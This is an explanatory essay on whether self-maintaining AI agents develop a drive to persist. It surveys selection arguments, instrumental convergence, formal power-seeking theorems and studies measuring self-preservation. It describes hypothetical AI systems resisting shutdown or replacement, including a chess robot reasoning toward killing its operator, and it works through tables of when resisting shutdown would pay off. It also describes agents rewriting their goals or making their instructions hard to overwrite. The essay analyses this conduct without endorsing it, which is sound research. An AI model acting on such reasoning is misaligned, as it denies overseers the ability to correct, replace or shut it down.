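# Must a self-maintaining artificial agent develop a drive to persist, and would that drive make it last?

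## What it means for a system to maintain itself and to have a drive to persist

A drive to persist is a standing tendency to spend effort on one's own continuation. Animals show this tendency when they eat, flee, hide and heal. Researchers have asked since at least 2008 whether artificial agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions toward some end) will have it too. That year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed self-preservation among the "basic AI drives". The question matters because people need to be able to switch off, correct or replace an AI system, and one that works to keep itself running may interfere.

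Writers disagree about where a drive to persist would come from. The essayist Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, attributes it to selection, because things that fail to keep themselves going disappear and whatever remains behaves as though bent on survival. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom attribute it to goals, since an agent that is no longer running cannot achieve any. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and their followers, consider it part of self-maintenance itself, which they see in the way a living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI systems need not acquire the drive as long as people decide which ones to copy.

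Some of this disagreement is about words. Rocks, cars and bacteria all persist, though in very different ways, and "drive" can mean anything from a useful reflex to an ultimate goal.

### Rocks, bananas and bacteria

A rock has passive durability, meaning that it lasts because nothing has yet destroyed it. Egbert (2021) calls such things "merely passively stable" in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*. A rock has needs in a limited sense, since it must stay below its melting temperature to remain a rock, but it does nothing to meet them.

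Many other things constantly fall apart but last because new matter and energy replace what they lose. A fountain, one of the examples in *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?*, holds its shape only while something keeps supplying both. For things like this, we have to ask what supplies the matter and energy.

Many things last because somebody else maintains them. A car can run for thirty years if its owner changes the oil and replaces the brakes. *Beyond domestication* recounts how people selected wild bananas for sterility and for fruit that forms without fertilisation, which produced a seedless plant that growers must propagate from pieces of existing plants. Each plant still runs its own metabolism, but the variety depends on people to continue. This arrangement has worked well for the banana, with world production above 140 million tonnes, but growers cultivate only a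 few genotypes on a large scale, which leaves the crop badly exposed to disease. A deployed AI model, meaning one that a company has put into service, also depends on people to maintain it. Technicians power the machines, replace failed parts and copy the files for as long as the company wants the model.

A bacterium maintains itself. *Glycemia Regulation* describes biological self-maintenance as a process in which an organism constantly produces, repairs and replaces its own components, and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings to stay far from equilibrium, the evened-out state toward which matter tends. In a cell, enzymes enable the chemical reactions that build more enzymes, among other things. *Naturalizing relevance realization* points out that the organism dies if this renewal stops.

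Self-maintenance comes in degrees. Lundh (2025), in *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, describes the philosopher Mark Bickhard's contrast between a candle flame and a bacterium. The flame stays hot enough to burn because its heat vaporises wax and makes air rise, which brings in oxygen and carries off waste. But it cannot switch to another process when the wax runs low. A bacterium can switch between swimming straight on when it is heading toward more sugar and tumbling when it is heading toward less, which points it in a new direction. Bickhard calls this switching between ways of staying alive "recursive self-maintenance", which is roughly what people mean by a self-maintaining system that adapts.

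Egbert adds the idea of viability, which is how well such a system is keeping itself going against its own tendency to fall apart. We can ask this about the system, but not about a rock, because the system's existence is a process with a rate. Some bacteria steer by their viability, responding to how fast their own metabolism is running and not to the food outside. Biologists can tell whether bacteria are sensing their metabolism or the food by studying mutants that can no longer digest a certain food. If the mutants still swim toward it, they must be sensing the food itself, because it no longer does anything for their metabolism.

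An AI agent that rented its own servers, and moved to new ones when the old ones failed, would do part of the work of maintaining itself, but people would still make the chips and run the power stations.

### One robot, three kinds of drive

Imagine a household robot that sweeps floors and drives to its dock to recharge when its battery runs low. To an observer, the robot appears to be looking after itself, but quite different designs could produce this behavior.

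Suppose a robot's software has a single rule, which sends the robot to its dock when its charge falls below 20 per cent. The software contains nothing about the future or the robot itself, but the behaviour still helps the robot keep running, which is all an as-if drive requires. Egbert's oil droplets show that such a drive can need very little machinery. In the laboratory version, a reaction on the surface of a droplet in alkaline water produces molecules that change the surface tension. This makes the surface flow, which pushes the droplet toward more alkaline water, where the reaction runs fastest. The reaction thereby carries itself toward the conditions it needs, although nothing in the droplet represents survival or anything else.

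Now suppose that the robot plans. It aims to have the floor clean by six o'clock and predicts that its battery will die halfway across the kitchen, so it recharges first. This is an instrumental drive, because the robot pursues continuation as a means to its objective. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), any planner favours continuing when V(continue) > V(stop), where V is the value that the agent's own criterion assigns to each policy, given all its consequences, good and bad. This condition can easily fail. If the floor is already clean, or a second robot is about to take over, the robot gains nothing by recharging.

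The engineer could also have given the robot a final drive by writing its continued running into its objective, to be secured whether or not any floor needs sweeping. Boudry and Friederich reserve the serious sense of "selfish" for this sort of case, in which an AI system understands its own situation and has its continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with human safety or human orders, comes close to an instruction to build such a system. Boudry, writing alone in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, thinks engineers should reject the law for that reason.

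An instrumental or final drive that succeeds is also an as-if drive, since the behaviour does promote continuation. But an as-if drive need not be instrumental or final, and a good deal of loose argument about AI survival rests on assuming that it is.

Telling the three robots apart requires an experiment similar to the one with the mutant bacteria. If a faulty gauge reads low when the battery is full, the rule-bound robot will still go to the dock, while a planner that can check the true charge will keep sweeping. If another robot takes over the sweeping, the planner no longer has a reason to recharge, but the robot with the final drive still does.

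When an AI agent's objectives come from training, no specification shows whether it seeks to persist for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Agents of the two kinds can act almost identically, so *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines their internal states instead. Its hypothesis is that a final drive, one to persist for its own sake, leaves the parts of an agent's internal state more tightly correlated with one another. It measures this with entanglement entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. The method sorted agents in a simple grid world with 100 per cent accuracy, but the experimenters already knew those agents' objectives, so the result is far from showing that the method would work on a large language model. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, counts as self-preservation anything an agent does that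 blocks, postpones or undoes a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it. It records the agent's stated reason separately, since that reason can differ from what drives its actions. This seems sensible for measurement, but a positive result alone does not show which kind of drive produced it.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting a drive to persist in any self-maintaining agent goes like this:

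1. Organised things decay, or something removes them.
2. Lasting therefore takes work.
3. A system that does this work itself, and adapts how it does it, directs effort at its own continuation.
4. Systems that do not direct effort at their own continuation cease to exist.
5. So any self-maintaining agent that we find will have a drive to persist.

Step 2 doesn't account for the rock, and step 4 doesn't account for the rock, the car or the banana. Both steps must be limited to things that are not durable on their own, and step 4 must be further limited to things that nobody else looks after. Step 4 is then hard to deny, but it no longer covers most AI systems now in use, because people look after them very carefully.

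If "drive" means an as-if drive, step 5 follows from step 3 alone, because a self-maintaining system is by definition one whose activity keeps it going. Step 4 explains why such systems are the ones still around. The argument needs another premise, about what the system represents or aims at, to establish an instrumental or a final drive.

Freestone accepts all five steps and relies most on the fourth, which Freestone admits is a tautology. Freestone also holds that even survival is not strictly a goal, so the conclusion means only that the agent acts as if it had a drive to persist.

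Omohundro and Bostrom can accept the first three steps, and they don't need the fourth. A capable planner could work out on its first day of operation that stopping would defeat its goal, even if it had no failed predecessors. Their conclusion is broader than step 5 in one way, because it also covers agents that people maintain. The drive they predict is instrumental, a means to the agent's goal.

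For the followers of Maturana and Varela, the conclusion depends on step 3 and not on step 4, though step 4 may well be true on their view. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* quotes the pair's definition of autonomy as "the condition of subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". If autonomy is defined this way, a system that did not work to keep itself going would not be autonomous at all.

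Boudry and Friederich accept that things decay and that lasting takes work, but they deny step 4 as a claim about AI under present conditions. Breeders have kept many lines of dogs going because the dogs were meek and obedient, and developers likewise choose which AI systems to build on and release. They accept a conditional version of step 5, that AI systems could come to put their own survival first if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

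Spinoza held in the *Ethics* that everything strives, so far as its own power allows, to "persevere in its being", a striving he called *conatus*. He derived this from the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out a gap in the argument, since a thing that does not strive to destroy itself might still strive for something other than its own persistence. For ordinary objects, the doctrine is most plausible as a principle of inertia. Spinoza also wanted it to explain why people actively try to preserve themselves, which is much the same stretch as going from an as-if drive to a final one.

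### Which system is supposed to last?

It is fairly clear what lives or dies in the case of a bacterium, but an AI system has several candidates, and they end in different ways.

| What "the system" might be | What it consists of | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of numbers that training produces | Deletion of every copy |
| Running instance | One run of those weights on a conversation or task | The end of the run |
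| Agent with memory | Weights together with instructions and stored notes that carry over between runs | Loss of the memory, or changes too large for it to count as the same agent |
| Lineage | A series of models in which each succeeds the last | Developers make no more successors |

A model's stored weights persist almost as passively as a rock, and deletion is a far greater threat to them than decay. A running instance needs constant power, and most instances end within minutes or hours without anyone considering it a loss.

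Even "running instance" is ambiguous. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the physical instance (the particular hardware running the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware). The physical instance is a poor candidate for a lasting individual, because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California while each server handles many other conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, settles on something close to the virtual instance, a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. The thread can continue even if the model changes partway through.

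The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that successive steps of a language model's computation share little beyond the written transcript and the same abstract weights, and that the continuing conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal information that never appears in the transcript. By their count, when the mid-sized model Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st word-piece of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. That is a fair answer to the claim that the steps share little. The dispute may matter less here than it seems to, because an agent could act to preserve certain files whether or not philosophers would count those files as the agent.

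In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose identifying AI agents by their goals, so that one agent is whatever collection of models, instances or threads acts toward a coherent set of ends. Whether a shutdown threatens an agent then depends on which of these share its goals. If all the instances of a model share their goals, ending one conversation is no loss to the agent, because the others carry on. If each thread has its own goals, ending that conversation ends an agent. This bears on Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its Claude models, which it made partly because of the risk that models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues observe that such a promise can induce an agent to accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares that agent's goals.

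Their criterion leaves some cases unresolved. An agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new memory, and the criterion doesn't specify when it becomes a different agent. If an agent is copied, the two successors have an equal claim to be the original. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) offers a criterion closer to users' concerns, under which an AI system persists as long as it performs the same function at the same level of trustworthiness. A diagnostic tool whose accuracy slipped would then no longer be the same system, even if all its files were intact.

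Which argument applies also depends on the choice of unit. Selection acts on what people or machines copy, which means weights and lineages, and a lineage can flourish even as its members are replaced. Freestone similarly points out that an organism's body lasts a lifetime, while its genes last much longer. An instrumental drive, by contrast, belongs to whatever has the goal, which may be a single instance with an hour's work left.

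## The argument that systems without a drive to persist disappear

If a drive to persist comes from selection, nobody has to design it and no AI has to work out that survival is useful, because the systems without the drive will disappear.

### Freestone's case

Freestone begins with an AI whose owner has asked it to manage a schedule. The usual worry is that a competent AI would realise it can't manage anything once someone switches it off, and would therefore protect itself. Freestone agrees that AI systems could come to protect themselves, but thinks this reasoning is backwards because it starts with the task and treats survival as a means to it.

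Freestone starts from the premise that something that has crumbled or been deleted can't pursue a goal. Freestone argues that self-perpetuation therefore has priority over every other goal, since they all depend on it and a thing could pursue it alone. Freestone concludes that other goals arise only when they help whatever is pursuing them to persist.

The essay's main example is *Aliivibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria glow, which hides the squid's silhouette from predators swimming below, and the squid feeds them sugar. Glowing in open water would only expose them to predators. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a signalling substance and lights up when there is a lot of it nearby, which happens when the bacterium is in a crowd and so probably inside a squid. The bacteria have no idea what they are doing, although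 they seem to be pursuing a goal. Freestone thinks they have this signalling circuit because it kept their ancestors fed and reproducing, while countless other circuits failed.

Freestone expects the same of AI. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, would have to put self-preservation first or it would never make any, and it would make them only if doing so somehow helped it survive. Freestone concludes that we are safe from rogue AI as long as nothing connects the tasks we give AI systems to their own survival and reproduction. Sorting invoices does not help an AI survive, so an AI given that task should still need people to make it work, as other machines do. This reassurance would not extend to an agent that kept the money it earned and spent it on its own servers, because its work would help keep it running.

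Freestone admits some exceptions. Predators sometimes eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can be so virulent that it dies out along with its host. In the same way, an AI could gain immense power, destroy humanity while pursuing a pointless goal, and then stop because nobody was left to run the power stations. These exceptions seem to matter more than Freestone allows. If something can pursue a goal that does nothing for its survival, even briefly, then the safety rule doesn't hold, because an AI with no stake in its own future could still do terrible harm in the time it has.

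The step from survival as a precondition to survival as a goal is also weak. A surgeon has to be awake to operate, but staying awake is not the goal of the operation. And the system only has to last until it finishes its task. An AI agent that takes twenty minutes to book a flight can rely on a company's data centre to keep it running for that time, without making any effort of its own to survive.

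### Selection without offspring

Freestone's examples come from biology, where organisms reproduce, but the argument is meant to cover any system. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), had already given it that scope. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, started from the observation that systems generally settle into equilibrium, a state they don't leave by themselves. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria. A marble dropped into a bowl can start anywhere on its surface, but it ends up at the bottom. Leaving some states and staying in others amounts to selection, even though nobody chooses. Ashby wrote, "Every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web, *PRINCIPLE OF SELF-ORGANIZATION*).

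In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby tried to explain how the process that leaves a marble at the bottom of a bowl could eventually produce creatures that defend themselves and adapt. In the summary of his argument in the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, the states that remain are "exceptionally resistant" to whatever changes the system undergoes. Forms that produce more of the same form are especially resistant. Within a stable part of a larger system, the components work together against disturbance. When the disturbances differ from one generation to the next but stay the same within each generation, the forms that last best are those that can learn.

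Ashby's homeostat, a machine meant to model this kind of adaptation, had a few essential variables that needed to stay within limits. When one of them strayed too far, a higher level of the machine rewired the lower level at random. If the new wiring worked, the machine carried on, and otherwise it failed. The machine behaved as though it were trying to stay within its limits, although it only rewired itself at random and tested the result.

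An obvious objection is that a dead organism or a crashed computer is also at equilibrium. In a passage reproduced in *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019), Ashby argued that lifelessness on the early Earth was almost an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a single deviation could start a self-reinforcing process that moved further and further away from it. That may be true of a planet with the right chemistry and enough time, but a crashed computer stays crashed until someone restarts it. The notebook entry also points out that Ashby overstated the general claim, because some chaotic systems that conserve energy wander through nearly all of their possible states and never settle.

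Biologists have argued about a narrower version of the idea. W. Ford Doolittle was an early critic of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth in ways that generally benefit life. There is only one Gaia, and it has no offspring, so ordinary natural selection cannot act on it. According to Arthur and Wilkinson's *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026), Doolittle has become much more sympathetic to the hypothesis since 2014 and has argued that biologists should count selection by survival alone as a form of natural selection. Thomas's *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (2026) lists other systems that persist without clearly reproducing, such as networks of molecules from before life began, communities of microbes, and tumours.

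Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, describe the most general version of this argument, using a snowstorm as an example. Snowflakes have no parents and inherit nothing, but the sturdier ones last longer, so they make up a growing share of the snow on the ground. On this account, natural selection is the special case in which what lasts is the information for making copies. Success then depends on the difference between how fast copies appear and how fast they perish.

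Sorting is severely limited, though, because it doesn't build on earlier improvements. When sturdy snowflakes pile up, the next one to fall is no sturdier than it would have been otherwise. Organisms inherit improvements, so a later improvement usually arises in an individual that already has the earlier ones, and over many generations this can produce an eye. Toman and Flegr think that sorting alone can establish only traits that need one or two changes. In an agent that plans, a drive to persist seems to need many changes, as an eye does, because the agent has to notice threats, predict what they will do and choose a response. Sorting could preserve such a drive once it existed, but something else would have to build it, such as training, deliberate design or natural selection (if AI development turns out to meet the conditions for it).

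Some recent work suggests that survival without copying can achieve more than this. *From episodes to populations* describes a model called stability-driven assembly, in which entities meet at random, combine and fall apart. Combinations that last longer become more common, and so are more likely to become parts of new combinations. A simulation with chemical symbols kept producing new structures for thousands of generations, despite having no copying and no target. According to *How Information Evolves* (2026), the starting conditions are nearly unavoidable in real chemistry, where some structures vanish almost at once and others survive for geological ages. How far the process goes in any given environment is an open question. It also needs a supply of new variants, since, as *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) points out, persistence without variation can leave a few kinds dominant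 and produce nothing new.

### A thousand systems

A hypothetical population of 1,000 systems shows how strong the effect can be. In it, 100 systems maintain themselves and 900 do not. The self-maintaining systems have a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, meaning that 5 per cent of those remaining are lost each year. The others have a hazard rate of 50 per cent. Nobody builds new systems, and no system changes kind.

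| Year | Self-maintaining systems left | Other systems left | Self-maintaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 5 | 77 | 28 | 73% |
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 99% |

Each year the ratio of self-maintaining systems to others grows by a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. After *t* years it is (1/9) × 1.9^*t*, so even a small minority quickly becomes the majority if the gap in hazard rates is large. Anyone who observed the survivors in year ten could reasonably conclude that such systems generally maintain themselves.

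In another version of the example, 100 systems have a drive to persist and 5 per cent of those remaining disappear each year. Another 100 have no drive, but their owners maintain them well enough that they disappear at the same rate. There are also 800 other systems, whose number halves every year. After ten years, about 60 systems remain in each of the first two groups and perhaps one in the third, so about half of the survivors have no drive to persist.

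The calculation uses only hazard rates, so it makes no difference whether a system lasts because it protects itself, because it is made of granite or because someone values it. If the owners did slightly better and lost only 4 per cent a year, the systems without a drive would slowly come to outnumber those with one, by about 13 to 8 after fifty years.

The result also depends on nobody adding new systems. Toman and Flegr make this point about the snowstorm, where flimsy flakes never disappear completely because more keep falling. If 100 new self-maintaining systems and 900 others arrive every year in the first example, each group grows until its yearly losses equal its yearly arrivals. This happens at 100/0.05 = 2,000 self-maintaining systems and 900/0.50 = 1,800 others. The self-maintaining share then settles at about 53 per cent and never gets near 99. This calculation seems more realistic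 because companies keep releasing new systems.

### The charge of tautology

If "good at surviving" just means "survived", the claim that survivors are good at surviving is empty. Freestone replies, "Sure, this is tautological. But you gotta admit it's hard to deny." Toman and Flegr concede that "the most persistent things last longest" is an axiom and that it looks trivial in a simple model. But they argue that real things interact, so how long one of them lasts depends on what else is around, and the results are hard to predict.

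Arthur and Wilkinson think selection by survival is important, but they still call it "(almost) a tautological observation". Applied to Gaia, its simplest form amounts to little more than the point that we wouldn't be here to discuss the matter if the Earth had been less hospitable. They think it starts to explain things when the entities that persist also change over time.

Freestone is right that a tautology is hard to deny, but this one is true whatever the survivors are like. Suppose that owners dislike systems that resist being replaced, and get rid of them. The 100 driven systems in the first example might then disappear at 60 per cent a year, and the other 900 still at 50 per cent. After five years, one driven system and 28 without a drive would be left. It would still be true that whatever was bad at lasting had gone, but the drive would have made systems worse at lasting.

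The argument therefore rests on the 5 per cent and 50 per cent figures, which are empirical claims. We can safely assume that AI systems differ in how long they last, as almost everything does, but much less safely that effort spent on survival causes the difference. Even an impressive ability to survive might not always help in the long run. Toman and Flegr suggest that the human brain, which allowed people to dominate the Earth, could also cause our early extinction through war or a failed experiment, in which case species that never evolved such a brain would outlive us.

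### From the survivors to a single agent

The average loss rate among the thousand systems fell from 45.5 per cent a year at the start to below 6 per cent by year ten, even though no system got better at surviving. The average fell because the systems that were bad at surviving disappeared sooner, leaving mostly good ones, whose own number fell from 100 to 60. Similarly, most people who reach the age of 100 are women because men tend to die younger.

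Even if most survivors have a drive to persist, it does not follow that a given agent must develop one, because an agent without the drive may disappear instead. The argument would also need some way for an individual agent to acquire the drive.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes a form of selection that requires neither copying nor a population. Suppose that an AI agent occasionally rewrites its own standing instructions, and that some versions are harder to overwrite than others. The harder ones will stay in place longer. If the agent alternates between an easily overwritten version that lasts one day on average and a hard-to-overwrite version that lasts a hundred, it will be running the second about 99 per cent of the time. For such gains to build up, each new state must also last about as long as the ones just before it, so that a durable state usually leads to another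 durable one.

This answers the objection, because here a single system does acquire a feature it lacked. But the feature only has to preserve itself. For example, an instruction never to edit a certain file could last for years without helping to keep the agent running.

Selection may not produce a desire for the thing selected, even after working on behaviour for a very long time. A commenter on Freestone's essay observed that people evolved to reproduce, yet many of them want sex without the children. They pursue a proxy that used to go along with reproduction. The commenter thought the same could happen with AI. An AI system persists mostly by satisfying its developers, who then give it more computing power and upgrade it, so it might end up wanting to satisfy them and not caring about the upgrade. Freestone answered that how future AIs will reproduce is still uncertain, and that although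 people can separate sex from reproduction, if enough of them do so, "we will assuredly start to disappear".

That may be true of the species in the long run, but it doesn't refute the commenter's point. Individuals still act on their own wants in the meantime, and a proxy can last as long as it coincides with survival. The difference between wanting the proxy and wanting survival matters most when the two conflict. An AI that wants to satisfy its developers will accept replacement if that would satisfy them, whereas an AI that wants to last will not, even though the two may have behaved identically until then.

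### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An intelligent agent might also anticipate the filter and change itself in advance. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explore this possibility for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. They represent what an AGI cares about as a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number according to how much the AGI values it.

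Normally an AGI would refuse to change its utility function. If it wants paperclips, it will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep the old one. The exception is when other agents can see at least part of what the AGI wants and treat it accordingly. In the paper's opening story, programmers consider switching off a paperclip maximiser because they fear it. The maximiser rewrites itself so that it really does care about them, since an AGI that cares about both people and paperclips will still make more paperclips than one that is switched off.

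Miller and colleagues then consider extreme competition. They imagine many AGIs with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive, where falling slightly behind is fatal and the AGIs don't agree among themselves to compete less. Every day each AGI meets another at random and plays a game in which both do better if they can trust each other. The only reliable way to win trust is to have a utility function that visibly favours cooperation. Let *p* be the share of an AGI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, with 1 − *p* left for everything else it cares about. A higher *p* brings in more resources. If most AGIs are at 0.60, one that moves to 0.61 gains an advantage, and the others must follow or starve. This repeats until *p* is close to 1. They compare this to firms in perfect competition, which compete away all their profits.

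The survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function, optimised for survival, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is "merely a possibility". There may be no single best utility function. Aggression helps an AGI when the others are passive but is disastrous when they are aggressive too, so a stable mix of aggressive and passive AGIs could result. The AGIs might also agree to limit *p*, and similar goals could make such an agreement easier. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would not face this competitive pressure.

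Those are demanding conditions, and the argument depends mostly on the requirement that falling slightly behind is fatal. Companies today keep plenty of AI models in service that are well behind the best, because they are cheaper or good enough for the job. Still, the paper identifies a reason for a particular agent to change, which the thousand systems lack. That reason comes from the agent's existing goals, so the argument no longer rests on selection alone.

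An agent with a utility function optimised for survival also need not have survival as its goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in and letting everyone know. Blackmailers would then mostly leave it alone, and it would probably last longer. But if one of them threatened to destroy it, it would refuse to give in, even if it was destroyed as a result.

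## The argument that any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running

An agent with a goal has a reason to keep running if it predicts that it will achieve less when switched off, even if it has no competitors and no ancestors. Omohundro and Bostrom made this argument years before anyone had built an AI agent capable enough to test it on, and other writers have since turned it into theorems. Few people dispute the mathematics, but there is disagreement about how much it implies for the agents that people will actually build.

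### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system able to improve itself will come to represent its goals as a utility function and act roughly as economists expect a rational agent to act. He expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Designers don't have to build these drives in, though they can try to counteract them.

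Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. Roboticists who are asked whether a robot is safe often answer that someone can always unplug it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that the chess robot would try to prevent this. The robot maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. It can't win any games in a future where it is unplugged, so that future has very low utility, and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because this would end the attempts permanently and its utility function, which counts chess games, gives no negative weight to murder.

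Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later simplified the argument so that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. A robot that wants to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play once someone has switched it off. This summary is accurate, but the conclusion depends heavily on whether the goal requires that particular robot to play. Suppose the owner wants to replace it with a better one. A robot whose goal is to play good chess itself has a reason to resist, but one whose goal is for good chess to happen has no reason to object, since its replacement would play better.

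Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that we could predict some of what a very capable AI would do without knowing its final goal.

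Bostrom was fairly cautious about survival in particular. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, he wrote that agents with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would still care about it instrumentally "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Both qualifications matter, and one can work out how much a given agent would care and under what conditions.

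### When resisting shutdown pays

Let *p*(run) be the chance that the goal is achieved if the agent keeps running, and *p*(stop) the chance if it stops. Let *G* be the value of the goal and *c* the cost of resisting, both measured in the agent's own utility. The agent gains from resisting shutdown only if

(*p*(run) − *p*(stop)) × *G* > *c*.

Suppose an agent has to reconcile a company's accounts. Resisting shutdown would lower its utility by 5, perhaps because resistance takes effort or because the agent also cares somewhat about obeying its operators.

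| Situation | Chance if it runs | Chance if it stops | Value of the goal | Gain from running | Does it resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do the work | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| A successor would do it almost as well | 0.9 | 0.88 | 100 | 2 | No |
| A successor would do it better | 0.9 | 0.95 | 100 | −5 | No, it gains by stopping |
| The accounts are already done | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | No |
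| A successor would do it almost as well, but far more is at stake | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1,000 | 20 | Yes |

The agent has the same goal in the first two rows but does opposite things. With a value of 100 and a cost of 5, resistance is pointless if the successor has a better than 85 per cent chance of success. The third row resembles an exception in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, where the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. The same page mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would also have little reason to keep running.

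In the last row, an agent that cares enormously about its goal will resist being replaced even if resisting improves the odds of achieving it by only two points. A good successor therefore prevents resistance only if the stakes are moderate or resisting has large drawbacks for the agent.

The condition so far assumes that resistance always works. If it works only one time in twenty, the gain in the first row falls from 90 to 4.5, which is less than the agent loses by resisting, so it does better to let people switch it off. But as agents become more capable, they will probably get better at resisting and lose less by doing so. An agent could therefore go from accepting shutdown to resisting it without any change in its goal.

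The argument also assumes that an agent promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal. The probabilistic account is natural for an agent that maximises expected utility, but less obviously right for one that follows rules or habits.

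### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to check whether Omohundro's reasoning holds when every step is explicit. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions produce more resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows a plan that maximizes the total.

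Suppose nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's utility, and some actions there would eventually yield more resources than they use, as building solar panels does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those actions are compatible with an optimal plan, at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan does so. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. The condition for resisting shutdown is the same, except that here the loss is the damage to the region.

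They illustrate the theorems with a universe of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or permanently scrambled. Burning a bit scrambles it and releases one unit of energy, which the agent can spend to turn a 0 into a 1. In one example, the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which starts as 000, and is indifferent to region B, which starts as 111. Its best plan is to burn everything in B and use the energy to turn A into 111. This would harm any people living in B, even though the agent has no wish to harm them.

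The model represents self-preservation less well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that a paperclip maximiser has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. But the agent in their model stands outside the universe, so it has no body to damage. They admit they can represent its death only crudely, for instance with a rule that removes all its useful actions once certain regions reach certain states.

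Even so, the rule is enough to show what the agent would lose by dying. If the agent in the example dies after changing one bit, region A ends with one 1 and two 0s, so the agent loses two 1s by dying. If something else were going to change the other two bits, the agent would lose nothing by dying. The model therefore supports Omohundro's argument with its middle clause included.

### Three reward functions in four

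Another way to make the argument precise is to ask what proportion of goals would favour staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answer this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

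A small example illustrates most of the argument. An agent can go to a workshop, a library, a garden or shutdown, and can stay in any of them forever. We draw a reward for each of the four independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for a quarter of reward functions and staying on is best for the rest.

This takes quite a few assumptions:

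- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows how its actions move it between them.
- It can reach all four outcomes, and reaching one is no harder than reaching another.
- It finds the optimal policy and never makes a mistake.
- It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens on the way counts.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and it has a reward like any other state.
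- The rewards are independent, come from the same distribution, and never tie.

If there were a hundred lasting outcomes instead of four, shutdown would be best for only one reward function in a hundred. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes possible. Under the same game rules, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

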